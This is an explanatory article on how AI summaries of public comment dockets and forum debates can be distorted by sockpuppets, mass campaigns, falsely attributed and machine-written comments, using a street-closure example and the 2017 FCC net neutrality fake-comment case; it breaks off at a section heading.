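# How an AI should summarize or close a public discussion that may be flooded by sockpuppets

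## What the assistant is asked to do

Governments, websites and civic groups often ask the public a question and get back more text than anyone can comfortably read. The person who has to report on the responses may ask an AI assistant, a system that usually runs on a language model, to summarize the discussion or to close it, which means ending it with a statement of its outcome. The assistant works from the text it receives. Some of that text may come from one person writing under many names, from software, or from thousands of supporters sending the same letter, supplied by an organiser. How much weight such input deserves depends on what the user wants to know, which a request like "tell me what the comments say" doesn't specify.

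### Where the discussions take place

The largest collections are in agency dockets, the public files in which government agencies collect comments on rules they have proposed. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish a proposal, invite "data, views, or arguments" from anyone, and answer significant comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathers 42.3 million comments that 44 federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission alone received 30.6 million of them, most in a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, where many came from mass campaigns.

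Agency staff and contractors are the first to read a docket. They sort the comments and split them into parts, as EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* explains for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. At least seven federal agencies now report using AI tools for some of this work. Officials then write the final rule, and if someone sues, a court considers whether the agency reasoned from the evidence to its decision.

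Those officials use what reaches them. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the provisions that agencies later changed, and had a language model judge whether the agency had borrowed the commenter's words. The model judged that it had for 10.8% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. These rates are rough, because only about 80% of the "borrowed" labels held up when people reviewed a sample. Still, someone whose comment is left out of a summary can lose a chance to influence the rule.

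Forum and wiki debates are smaller, and the participants run them. On Wikipedia, editors argue over whether to delete an article, and then one of them, the closer, writes down the result. The closer determines consensus, meaning the degree of agreement, by weighing the arguments rather than counting votes. The main readers are the people who just finished arguing, and they will notice a bad close. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, a poor summary on a contentious subject can cause days or weeks of needless debate before editors overturn it.

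On a deliberation platform, an organiser poses a question, participants submit opinions or short statements, and software combines them into an overview of the group's views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) discusses summaries that condense thousands of contributions for use in policy. Their readers are therefore officials, organisers, and participants who want to see their own views reflected. A Wikipedia editor can scroll up to read the original discussion, but an official who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice what it left out.

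### Four kinds of suspect input

People tend to call all dubious input "fake" or "bots". Four terms are worth keeping apart:

- A sockpuppet is an account that poses as a separate person but belongs to someone who already takes part.
- An organised campaign is a large set of submissions that one organiser prompted, and the people who sent them may be real and willing.
- A falsely attributed comment is one that somebody filed under the name of a person who did not submit it.
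- A machine-written comment is one whose text came from software, whether or not a real person stands behind it.

Sockpuppets are mostly a problem on forums, where accounts have histories and reputations. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report on federal rulemaking, covers the other three and uses the term "malattributed" for comments filed under someone else's name.

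The categories overlap. An advocacy group can ask a chatbot for a letter and send it to members who read it, agree and submit it. This is an organised campaign of machine-written comments in which nobody has lied about who is speaking. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, makes a similar distinction. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking, but it would not stop people from using AI to write or edit their own comments. It objects to bots that file fraudulent comments reflecting no real person's views.

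An assistant can rarely see that line, because it has little more than the text and perhaps the names and times of submission. In practice, it meets a suspect bloc, a group of submissions that show signs of common origin but that nobody has proved fake.

### A street closure

Suppose a town proposes closing a street to cars and asks for comments. It receives 1,200, with 300 in favour and 900 against. Of those against, 600 closely resemble one another and arrived in a single night. One of these 600 is the only comment to mention that the street is an ambulance route. The town clerk gives all the comments to an assistant and asks what people said.

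The 600 suspect submissions may have come from members of a residents' association who were emailed a template after dinner, or from one shopkeeper with a grudge who used a script to send them all. Their similarity and timing fit both explanations.

### Three requests that sound alike

The clerk may want a list of the points people made, or may want to know how many people are for and how many against. Or the council may be waiting to hear the outcome of the consultation. The 600 comments distort the result of each task in a different way.

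The assistant may be asked to list the points people made, in which case each point counts once, however many people make it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that its staff can often learn more from a single comment with good evidence behind it than from a thousand copies of a form letter. The staff who handle comments seem to want this kind of help most. According to Erickson (2026), they ask chatbots what the environmental groups said, what anyone said about erosion, and which passages to re-read before a meeting. One user Erickson quotes does not let AI read the letters at all and uses it as an index to find the right page.

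Fake comments can make a real point hard to find, and so can the usual defence against them. When the EPA judges that submissions are duplicates or near duplicates from a mass mailing, it posts one representative sample along with the total count. Spangher and colleagues similarly group near-identical comments and extract claims only from representatives of each group. This is a sensible way to handle millions of form letters, but in the street example it would probably lose the ambulance route, unless the software happened to pick the one letter in 600 that mentions it or detected that this letter differed from the rest. Points raised by only a few people are also common in real dockets. Among the provisions of federal proposals that drew any comment, the median number of comments was two.

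The other danger is a planted claim. If the shopkeeper invented the ambulance route, a summary that says residents reported it makes it seem more credible than it should. The town can check that claim with the ambulance service, but it has no similar way to check a letter describing a near miss outside the bakery last Tuesday if the letter's author does not exist.

Even with honest input, two competent assistants could give the clerk quite different lists from the same file. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a federal rule about what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Asked to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, the models produced between 137 and 237 different themes on average. All four put a comment under the same theme in only 1.4% of cases, and they gave three or four distinct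 readings of 78.3% of the comments. A fixed list of 17 categories from human experts raised full agreement to 29.9%, though Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid much of the disagreement without settling it. The study covered one docket, and a repetitive one, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model did worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority. If summaries already favor common views, sending 600 copies of one letter takes advantage of that bias.

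**Estimating what people think.** This task requires counting people, and every fake comment adds a person who doesn't exist. The street comments are 75% opposed to the closure with the bloc included and split 300 to 300 without it. The finding therefore depends entirely on whether the bloc is fake, which the assistant doesn't know.

Agencies already use tools that produce figures of this kind. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built one in-house because reviewing comments by hand takes its analysts a lot of time and effort. Its team had already used software to sort comments on a quarantine rule by topic and sentiment. The new tool also labels each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The CDC team chose generative AI because a classifier trained on one rule's arguments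 might not work on the next rule, according to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services' inventory of AI projects. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

Models are good at this labelling. The four models that Najera and colleagues tested matched human labels of support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time on a check set of 150 comments. But accurate labelling does not protect against the 600 fake comments. An assistant could label all 1,200 street comments correctly and still report 75% opposition from a town that is evenly split.

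The summary could also be wrong even if none of the comments are fake, because the commenters aren't a random sample of the town. They wrote because they cared, or because a neighbour or an association encouraged them, and the other residents didn't comment. The assistant can report that three quarters of the comments oppose the closure, but the comments alone don't show that three quarters of residents oppose it.

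**Declaring an outcome.** An outcome needs a rule for getting from the discussion to a result, and someone with the authority to apply it. Wikipedia has both. Its advice describes the closer's role as "descriptive, not prescriptive", meaning that the closer reports what the editors decided rather than deciding for them. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (2025) tests whether a model can predict the outcome of a deletion debate from its text. This is a narrower skill than closing, because a model can learn what closers usually do with similar debates without learning to check whether several participants are the same person.

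An agency docket has no outcome in this sense, since officials decide and the comments inform them. The EPA says AI may pick out substantive comments, separate and sort their arguments, and summarize individual comments, while humans draft the responses. But the National Law Review describes a pilot in the agency's Region 8 office in which generative AI both summarizes public comments and drafts responses, so it also has to judge whether commenters are right.

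If a head count decides the outcome, fake comments distort it as they would an estimate, but the error now affects a decision. If the rule is to weigh the arguments, 600 copies of an argument should count for no more than one, though whether they do depends on who does the weighing. Raso (2025) had a generative model draft a final transportation rule and compared it with the one the department issued. The model's policy choices followed the number of comments behind each position too closely, while summarizing the comments looked like a more promising use. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the test is poor evidence of how often this happens today, but it does show that a model asked for a decision can easily end up counting comments.

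Such floods may already have changed decisions. Skerry cites Southern California's air-quality authority, which rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the rejection.

The opposite mistake is to discount comments from real people, giving them less weight than others, or none, when judging the outcome. If the 600 street comments came from a residents' association, an assistant that dropped them on suspicion of spam would exclude half the people who wrote in. Whoever controls the discounting can also abuse it. In Government Executive, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that officials could tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

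The clerk's one sentence covers all three requests, and a reader can easily confuse them. The council can take a tally of comments for a poll of residents, and the newspaper can then report it as a verdict. The assistant has to decide what it may say about the discussion when it has 1,200 comments, 600 of which it can't vouch for, and a single unconfirmed claim about ambulances.

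## What a comment contributes: facts, arguments or preferences

The clerk can check the ambulance route, so it doesn't matter who wrote the letter about it. Suppose most of the other writers in the suspect bloc say only that they want the street kept open to cars. If those writers don't exist, the council learns nothing from their letters about what residents want. So the damage a fake author does depends on what the comment contributes, and American administrative law already sorts comments in roughly this way.

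### What agencies have to consider

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant matter in the "data, views, or arguments" it receives and to publish a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Data are facts, whether crash statistics or one driver's account of a crash. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion. The kind of view that people dispute is the bare preference, such as "please don't do this".

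Courts require more than the short text suggests. When someone challenges a rule, the agency has to show that it considered and answered any comment that raised a significant issue, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). EDGI explains that the Environmental Protection Agency's lawyers look for language in comments that hints at a lawsuit, because a court can strike down all or part of a rule if the agency failed to consider a comment properly.

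The issue a comment raises triggers this duty, so one letter is enough. Another 50,000 copies don't add to what the agency has to answer.

This is much of what lawyers mean when they say that rulemaking is not a vote. Voters don't have to give reasons for their choice, and *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013) points out that an election result stands even if exit polls show that many of them were misinformed. An agency has to analyse costs and risks, compare alternatives, respond to criticism and explain why its choice is the best one the statute allows. It can't do something the statute forbids, even if 90% of commenters ask for it.

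### What a fake author takes away

The case for treating fake comments differently according to their content rests on three premises:

1. A reader can check an argument without knowing who wrote it.
2. First-hand testimony is evidence only if a real witness stands behind it.
3. A preference counts only if a distinct person holds it.

If all of these hold, a fake author makes a preference worthless, weakens testimony and does not affect an argument. Suppose one of three letters about the street points out that the diverted traffic would pass the primary school, which anyone can confirm with a map. Another describes a near miss outside the bakery, and it loses most of its force if the writer is invented. The third says "keep our street open", which has no content without a real writer. Wikipedia's closers follow a related rule that an invalid argument stays invalid no matter how many people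 support it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States comes close to this position. It warns that false attribution can make a comment less informative, especially when the commenter claims first-hand experience of the situation. But it also allows for agencies relying on comments they know are falsely attributed, and asks them to put an anonymised version in the docket and disclose what they did. This advice makes sense only if a comment can keep some of its value when its real author is unknown.

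All three premises need some repair, though.

**Arguments.** Suppose a structural engineer writes that the old bridge on the diversion route can't carry the extra lorries. If the letter includes the calculations, another engineer can check them without knowing who wrote it. If it cites only thirty years of experience, it is testimony, and the reader has to trust the writer's judgement. That testimony is worthless if the engineer is invented, except perhaps as a reason to have the bridge inspected. Many technical comments combine argument and testimony. A valid calculation may start from a load that the writer claims to have measured, and the reliability of that measurement depends on the writer's honesty and competence.

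Checking also takes time, which the first premise ignores. Someone with a language model could send the town 400 different objections to the closure, all of them sound but nearly all trivial, such as that the new signs will need cleaning or that the map in the library will be out of date. Software that groups duplicates wouldn't help, because no two objections would be alike. *Randolph J. May on Mass Comments and the FCC's Net Neutrality Proceedings*, published in Notice & Comment, describes a cruder version of the problem. May, of the Free State Foundation, says the roughly 22 million form comments in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding often overwhelmed the Federal Communications Commission's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments that might contain useful data.

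An assistant can read all 400 objections to the street closure in minutes, but the council will read a page or two. The legal standard requires an agency to answer only significant points, and an assistant can likewise put first the points that would change the decision if they were true. One side can still tilt the summary by using software to search for every possible objection. If the other side doesn't do the same, an accurate list might contain forty sound points against the closure and five in favour, and readers could easily treat those counts as a score.

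**Testimony.** As the ambulance route shows, a claim from a fake author can still be true, but readers have one less reason to believe it. When the town can check a claim against another source, it doesn't matter who wrote it, and the claim can be assessed like an argument. The town can't check the near miss this way, so the writer's word is the only evidence. The boundary between the first two premises therefore depends on what the reader can check, and an assistant that has only the text can check much less than the clerk can.

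An invented story can also make a good general point. For example, a letter in the name of a wheelchair user who doesn't exist might describe a struggle over the cobbles on the diversion route. Anyone can see the cobbles, and they are hard on wheels, so the assistant can keep that point and drop the story. But the council still doesn't know whether anybody in town has this problem. According to Notice & Comment's *Nina A. Mendelson on the Value of Comments from Individual Members*, a statement by a University of Michigan law professor, it should matter to an agency that a comment on a disability rule comes from a wheelchair user. If so, a summary that says "a wheelchair user reported difficulty with the cobbles" repeats a false claim that should matter to the council.

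The number of comments matters for testimony too. Michael Herz, a professor at Cardozo Law School, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021). The Department of Education had rejected 98% of applications to a programme that forgives the student loans of people who work in public service for ten years. It asked the public what was going wrong with how it ran the programme, and by November 2021 it had 48,332 comments. About 28,000 of them contained all or part of one four-paragraph complaint about the cost of education and red tape, and a second campaign produced about 7,500 more, but these comments only repeated things the Department already knew.

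Herz thinks that 50,000 identical comments usually add nothing beyond what one comment says, but makes an exception for reports of experience. One applicant's report that an instruction was misleading is worth considering, but if 15,000 applicants report the same thing, there is clearly a problem with the instruction. A script that invented 14,999 of those reports would make one applicant's difficulty look widespread, even if that applicant's report was genuine.

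The same docket shows that having a real author doesn't make a comment useful. Herz estimates that 35,000 to 40,000 concerned people sent in generalities, though many of them could have described what went wrong with their own applications.

**Preferences.** The word "distinct" in the third premise excludes repeat comments from real people as well as fakes. Farina and colleagues report that the political scientist Stuart Shulman analyzed the e-mail addresses behind comments on three environmental rules. In the dockets on mercury pollution and polar bears, more than half of the e-mails came from people who had each sent between two and over 300 form comments. In the gray wolf docket, more than a quarter did. These people may all have been real, but a person's second identical letter doesn't add a second preference. Mendelson (2013), in *Should Mass Comments Count?*, proposed restricting how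 many identical comments one person can file on the same rule.

Different people who submit identical comments still express their own preferences. Mendelson notes in the Notice & Comment statement that companies pay lawyers to write their comments, and everyone still treats the views as the companies' own. The same reasoning applies to someone who signs a letter drafted by an environmental group. If the 600 street letters came from 600 members of the residents' association, 600 people oppose the closure, however little thought they gave the wording.

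### Whether preferences should influence agencies

Legal scholars and officials disagree about how an agency should treat a preference, even when a real person holds it. No one in this dispute wants to decide rules by majority vote or defends fake comments. The Conference said in a footnote to its advice that it was leaving the question open.

Mendelson makes the fullest case for paying attention to commenters' views in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform. The essay first argues that agencies can't lawfully refuse to consider views, because the statute covers "views" as well as data and arguments. Agencies also make many decisions that technical knowledge alone can't settle. The Bureau of Land Management has to balance scenery and recreation against mining and timber, and one federal rule depended partly on how much a nearby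 accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of people who use wheelchairs. Mendelson calls the warning about plebiscites a "red herring" because no one proposes holding one.

Considering a preference doesn't mean obeying it. When the Department of Transportation was writing a rule on airbag switches, many people wrote to demand the freedom to turn their airbags off, often out of largely unfounded fears. The letters revealed a misunderstanding that officials could address. The Department held focus groups and decided on a public information campaign instead of letting drivers switch airbags off freely.

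May worries about what happens once people believe that the number of comments matters. Both sides in the internet proceeding spent heavily on generating form comments that said little beyond "pro" or "con", and May argues that they must have expected having more comments to help them win. The statement in Notice & Comment endorses the view of another legal scholar, Richard Pierce, that the public mistakes the number of comments for an accurate measure of public opinion. May would like the Conference to study how to curb these "comment wars", but also values wide participation, both for the evidence it brings in and because people benefit from taking part in decisions that affect them.

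Farina and colleagues sort preferences by the thought behind them. Some are snap reactions, and some come from a group's appeal to its supporters. Others rest on balanced information and both sides' arguments, sometimes with a further judgement about what competing interests could accept. Elections count all of these equally, but Farina and colleagues argue that mass comments aren't good enough for rulemaking, even when the decision comes down to values, because these comments mostly express what a group has told its members, often selectively. More information can also change people's minds. In one exercise they cite, a majority wanted to cut American foreign aid, but once participants learned its share of the budget, a majority wanted to increase it.

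Farina and colleagues also object that people who answer an advocacy group's e-mail aren't a representative sample of any wider group. They still think it proper for the political appointees at the top of an agency to notice a campaign and the pressure it can create, but they want to keep its numbers away from the career staff who have to reason their way to a rule.

Two lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency, Garbow and McDermott (2014), replied to them directly in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, arguing that agencies can accept both thoughtful comments and form letters, since staff can group and count identical ones with little effort. They treat a signature on an advocacy group's letter as a way of saying "agree". They concede that it doesn't make the group's analysis more accurate, but argue that it shows how widely people value that analysis. They add that a large number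 of comments can alert an agency that more people care about an issue than it had assumed. They wrote before the 2017 flood and before language models made text nearly free to produce, and their inference from the number of comments to the number of people who care only works if the senders are real.

The sampling objection seems right, but the uses Mendelson has in mind mostly don't need a representative sample. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard set up zones for live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes and eventually abandoned them. Mendelson argues that if it had seriously sought public comment, it would have discovered how strongly people objected. A few hundred angry letters from boat owners could have shown this. Mendelson compares a large volume of comments to a yellow flag, a signal for the agency to talk to the communities concerned. A fake campaign can also produce that signal,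 but an agency that then talks to those communities has a fair chance of finding out that they don't hold the views in the letters.

Preferences also matter more for some decisions than for others. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must judge whether an animal is likely to survive, and Mendelson accepts that public affection for the animal has no direct bearing on that judgment. The street closure trades a quieter street against a longer drive, so residents' preferences are a large part of what the council needs to know. Invented commenters would therefore do more harm there than in a docket on wolf populations.

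### How agencies respond to mass campaigns

In practice, agencies seem to do little more than acknowledge mass e-mail campaigns. Farina and colleagues recount that Mendelson read agencies' explanations of several rules that had drawn such campaigns, and that in almost all of them the agency mentioned receiving the comments but didn't consider them further.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) reports a larger comparison, of 720 mass campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organisations on 21 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, but it cited the organisations' comments far more often, with an average of 14 references against three. The researchers also compared what commenters asked for with what changed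 in the final rule, on five points that included who the rule covered and when it took effect. Organisations' requests matched the changes 42% of the time, and campaigns' requests matched 26% of the time.

That gap doesn't prove that the agency dismissed comments because they came from campaigns, since the two groups wanted different things. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying across many agencies, points out another problem, which is that an environmental group may send a long technical comment from its lawyers and also run a form-letter campaign to support it. Comparing the two treats one lobbying effort as two rival ones. A better test is whether technical comments have more influence when a campaign backs them.

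The study tested this on a random sample of 31 rules that had drawn mass campaigns, plus 45 on which the same organisations had commented without a campaign. Research assistants grouped the commenters into coalitions and scored each from −2, where the rule moved against its requests, to 2, where it got most of what it wanted. There was little evidence that campaigns helped. In the basic model, with a campaign, coalitions of private interests scored about 0.4 points higher, which was not distinguishable from zero, and coalitions of public interest groups scored about a point lower. The best predictor of success was support for the agency's original proposal. Coalitions that supported it scored about 1.5 points higher.

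Groups more likely turn to the public when they already expect to lose than hurt themselves by campaigning. The design would also miss some kinds of influence, such as officials softening a draft because they see a campaign coming. The result is therefore consistent with either a small effect or none, but it gives little support to the idea that the number of comments alone changes rules.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* covers 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed to 54% of requests for clarification and 38% of requests for a change of substance. Whether one commenter or several had raised an issue made no difference to the outcome, although agencies wrote longer replies when several had. This is roughly what the legal standard would predict, but "several" commenters are far fewer than several thousand.

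Agencies' low regard for comment counts may have protected them from fakes. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), which draws on interviews with agency staff, reports no known evidence that such comments have done widespread substantive harm to rulemaking. If officials weren't counting preferences, inventing more of them would have achieved little. An AI assistant could unintentionally remove that protection. A model can end up counting comments, as in Raso's experiment, and a summary that opens with "75% of commenters oppose the rule" would give a count to an official who might never have asked for one.

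## Sockpuppets, organised campaigns and machine-written comments

A preference counts once for each person who holds it, but an assistant reading a docket sees only the comments. Comments can look fake when 600 letters share a paragraph or when one reads as if a chatbot wrote it, but real people sign shared letters and use chatbots. The assistant should therefore ask separately whether a distinct person agreed to submit the comment, whether someone organised it, and whether software wrote it.

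### Three independent questions

The answer to one question doesn't settle the others, so there are eight combinations. The street closure could produce all of them.

| Willing person? | Organised? | Software wrote it? | Example | What to discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No | A resident writes a letter | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | A resident with little English has a chatbot write up an objection | Details the resident may not have supplied |
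| Yes | Yes | No | A member signs the residents' association's template | Repeats of the same argument or story |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A member sends a letter that the association's chatbot composed | Repeats, and details the member may not have checked |
| No | No | No | Someone writes a letter by hand and signs a neighbour's name | The preference and any first-hand story |
| No | No | Yes | Someone does the same with a chatbot's letter | The preference and any first-hand story |
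| No | Yes | No | A firm files one letter under thousands of stolen names | The preferences and any first-hand stories |
| No | Yes | Yes | A script composes and files a new letter for each invented name | The preferences and any first-hand stories |

An AI should exclude a comment from a head count only if it doesn't represent a distinct person who agreed to it. The name on the comment may belong to nobody, to someone who never agreed to it, or to someone who has already commented under another name. The forger still counts as one person, so if the shopkeeper wrote all 600 suspect letters and hasn't commented openly, the AI should count them as one opponent of the closure.

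The hand-written letter forged under a neighbour's name is the hardest of these to notice. It matches no template and shows no trace of software, so a filter for either would miss it. Forging letters by hand is slow, which limits the damage in a docket with thousands of comments, but two hand-written sockpuppets could change the result of a forum debate with eight participants.

A template letter signed by a real person looks suspicious but is legitimate. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) describes form letters that work like the word game Mad Libs, with a short list of choices for each blank. Six blanks with three, two, four, five, three and four choices produce 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 versions of a letter. The paper argues that such letters are not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed a true name. Comments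 under made-up names or misused identities are always fraudulent, even if the wording is the same.

An organised campaign changes what repeated comments show. Six hundred signatures on a template count as 600 preferences but only one argument. Personal stories in a template need more care, because signers may not have had the experience themselves. If the template says "I have nearly been hit twice on the diversion route", 600 signatures are poor evidence of 1,200 near misses.

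Machine writing mainly makes the details in a comment less reliable. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot in Portuguese that her son walks to school along the diversion route and that she wants the street left open. The chatbot writes three paragraphs in fluent English, and she sends them. The preference and the fact about her son are hers, but if the chatbot added that other parents at the school share her worry, she never told it that and may not have noticed the sentence. An assistant summarizing the discussion can't tell which details she supplied, so it should count her as opposing the closure and attribute the claim about other parents only to her letter. Giving her comment less weight because of its fluent English would mostly penalise people who find formal writing difficult.

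### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The largest known case of fake comments includes most of these combinations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received 21.7 million electronic comments between 27 April and 30 August 2017, according to the Pew Research Center. In May 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the final total was more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake.

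A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A single college student produced about 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Investigators never traced the source of another 1.6 million, which also supported the rules.

**The industry's comments.** Broadband for America, a group that includes large internet providers and their trade associations, spent $4.2 million on the campaign. According to the attorney general's report, quoted in Law & Crime, the organisers believed that public support would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

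The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. Most of the comments were supposed to come from co-registration, in which a company offers consumers something in exchange for personal information and shows them other invitations alongside the offer. Someone signing up for a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product would see a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. The remaining 20% or so were supposed to come from online advertisements.

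Almost none of the lead generators asked people for consent. Fluent, which was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, "never asked a single person for their consent", according to the report as quoted in Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how another firm, LCX, copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016, while claiming that its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment. Most of the remaining names came from a list LCX had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. One comment from the wider campaign used the name of a man who had died seven years before.

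Broadband for America had hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. The attorney general's office criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law.

If the lead generators had done what they promised, the comments would have come from real people. An assistant would then have had to count them, even though many of those people would have agreed while trying to get a cheap film. Ticking a box beside a prize offer is weak evidence that someone cares about internet regulation, but that person has at least agreed to something, unlike someone whose name was copied from a data breach.

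**The student's comments.** The student was 19 and lived in California. To create the comments, the student used a website that generates fake names and a disposable e-mail service, according to TidBITS' *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021). Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that automated software submitted them. The 1.6 million untraced comments also used fake names, and many gave mailing addresses outside the United States. The industry's contractors, on the other side of the debate, mostly used real people's identities without permission.

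Six companies paid penalties to settle with the attorney general, three in 2021 and three in 2023. Law & Crime lists the 2021 payments, and Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023) lists the later ones and the number of comments for each company.

| Company | Fake comments in the FCC docket | Payment | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 2021 |
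| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 | 2021 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | 2021 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 2023 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2023 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000 | $85,000 | 2023 |

The comment figures add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because some of these firms passed on comments made by others. The payments total just over $5 million, including shares for Colorado and the San Diego District Attorney. Lead ID's payment comes to two cents for each comment it faked in this docket. The 2021 settlements also required the companies to change how they run advocacy campaigns.

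LCX also fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management in 2017 and 2018. Across all their campaigns, the lead generators produced more than a million fake comments for other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

### Why discarding the fakes doesn't leave a clean count

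The fake comments in this docket are hard to remove accurately because the two sides cheated in different ways, and a method that catches one kind of fake can miss the other. Removing exactly the fake ones would leave a little over four million comments to count.

Removing every comment with a disposable e-mail address would remove the student's 7.7 million comments and leave about 14.3 million. If the industry's 8.5 million comments stayed in because they used real people's details, they would make up 59% of the remainder. Repeal would then appear to have majority support even if every other comment opposed it.

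If the analyst instead contacts the people named and deletes a comment only when someone denies having sent it, this would at best remove the 8.5 million industry fakes. The 9.3 million fakes on the other side would stay, because they used the names of invented people, who can't deny anything. They would then make up 69% of the remaining 13.5 million comments. Partial cleaning can therefore be worse than none, since the fakes for and against repeal were nearly equal in number before the cleaning.

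Something close to the first case happened when Broadband for America paid the analytics firm Emprata to study the docket. eWeek reported that opinion appeared to favour repeal when Emprata set aside comments from "illegitimate" e-mail domains, and Broadband for America publicised that finding. But the same study found that more than 1.5 million unique comments supported keeping the rules and fewer than 24,000 supported repeal.

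Other analyses of unique comments also found majority support for keeping the rules. The data scientist Jeff Kao concluded that more than 99% of the unique, human-written comments supported them, according to Fortune (2017). The data company Gravwell put the share at over 95% of the comments it classed as organic, according to the Benton Institute's *More Than 80% Of All Net Neutrality Comments Were Sent By Bots*. Given this agreement, it is fairly safe to say that most people who wrote their own comments wanted to keep the rules.

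Counting only unique comments doesn't show what all the real commenters wanted, because it throws out real signatures along with the fakes. Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near duplicates and noted that many came from legitimate mailing campaigns. The analysts also disagreed about which comments were unique. Gravwell counted 3.86 million, while the Stanford study described in Cavanagh (2018), *Tide of Comments to FCC Favored Net Neutrality, Analysis Finds*, concentrated on about 800,000. A letter with blanks can also produce many different versions without a person behind any of them.

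James's office had internal documents and several years, and it still couldn't trace 1.6 million comments. An assistant with only the docket could responsibly report the strong lean among individually written comments, but it would have no basis for dividing the form letters into real and fake supporters or for giving a single percentage for public support.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

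In June 2021, a month after James published the findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted Recommendation 2021-1, which covers mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Conference is a federal body that studies how agencies work, and agencies don't have to follow its advice.

These three categories correspond roughly to the questions about organisation, software and people, although mass comments need not be organised. The Conference stresses that agencies may meet all three in one proceeding and shouldn't treat them alike. However, false attribution is defined on the assumption that the named person exists. The student's 7.7 million comments carried invented names, so they attributed views to no one. An agency could call them mass comments, or computer-generated ones if software also composed the text, but neither label identifies their main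 fault, which is that the names were invented.

For mass comments, the Conference recommends shared de-duplication software, which finds and groups identical or nearly identical text. The software should also help staff search for what is unique in each comment. Organisers can make this easier by filing one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies.

The advice on displaying comments allows agencies to post either one representative example of identical comments or only the parts that differ. In the street example, a list of the differences would make the ambulance route stand out. An agency that doesn't post every copy should explain what it has done and tell people how to confirm that their comment arrived. It should include the copies in any total it reports and consider giving people access to the full set.

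The Conference advises agencies to flag any computer-generated comments they can identify, or store them separately, and to record in the docket that they have done so. It also advises agencies that run their own websites to consider a tool such as reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a visitor is human. An agency that knowingly relies on a computer-generated comment should disclose this when it publishes the final rule, as it should with a falsely attributed comment.

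People who find their names on comments they didn't send should be able to report it, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove the comment or make it anonymous. This helps only victims who find out about the comment. Few people search federal dockets for their own names, and the dead man's family could have learned of the comment filed in his name only by chance or from an investigator.

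### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

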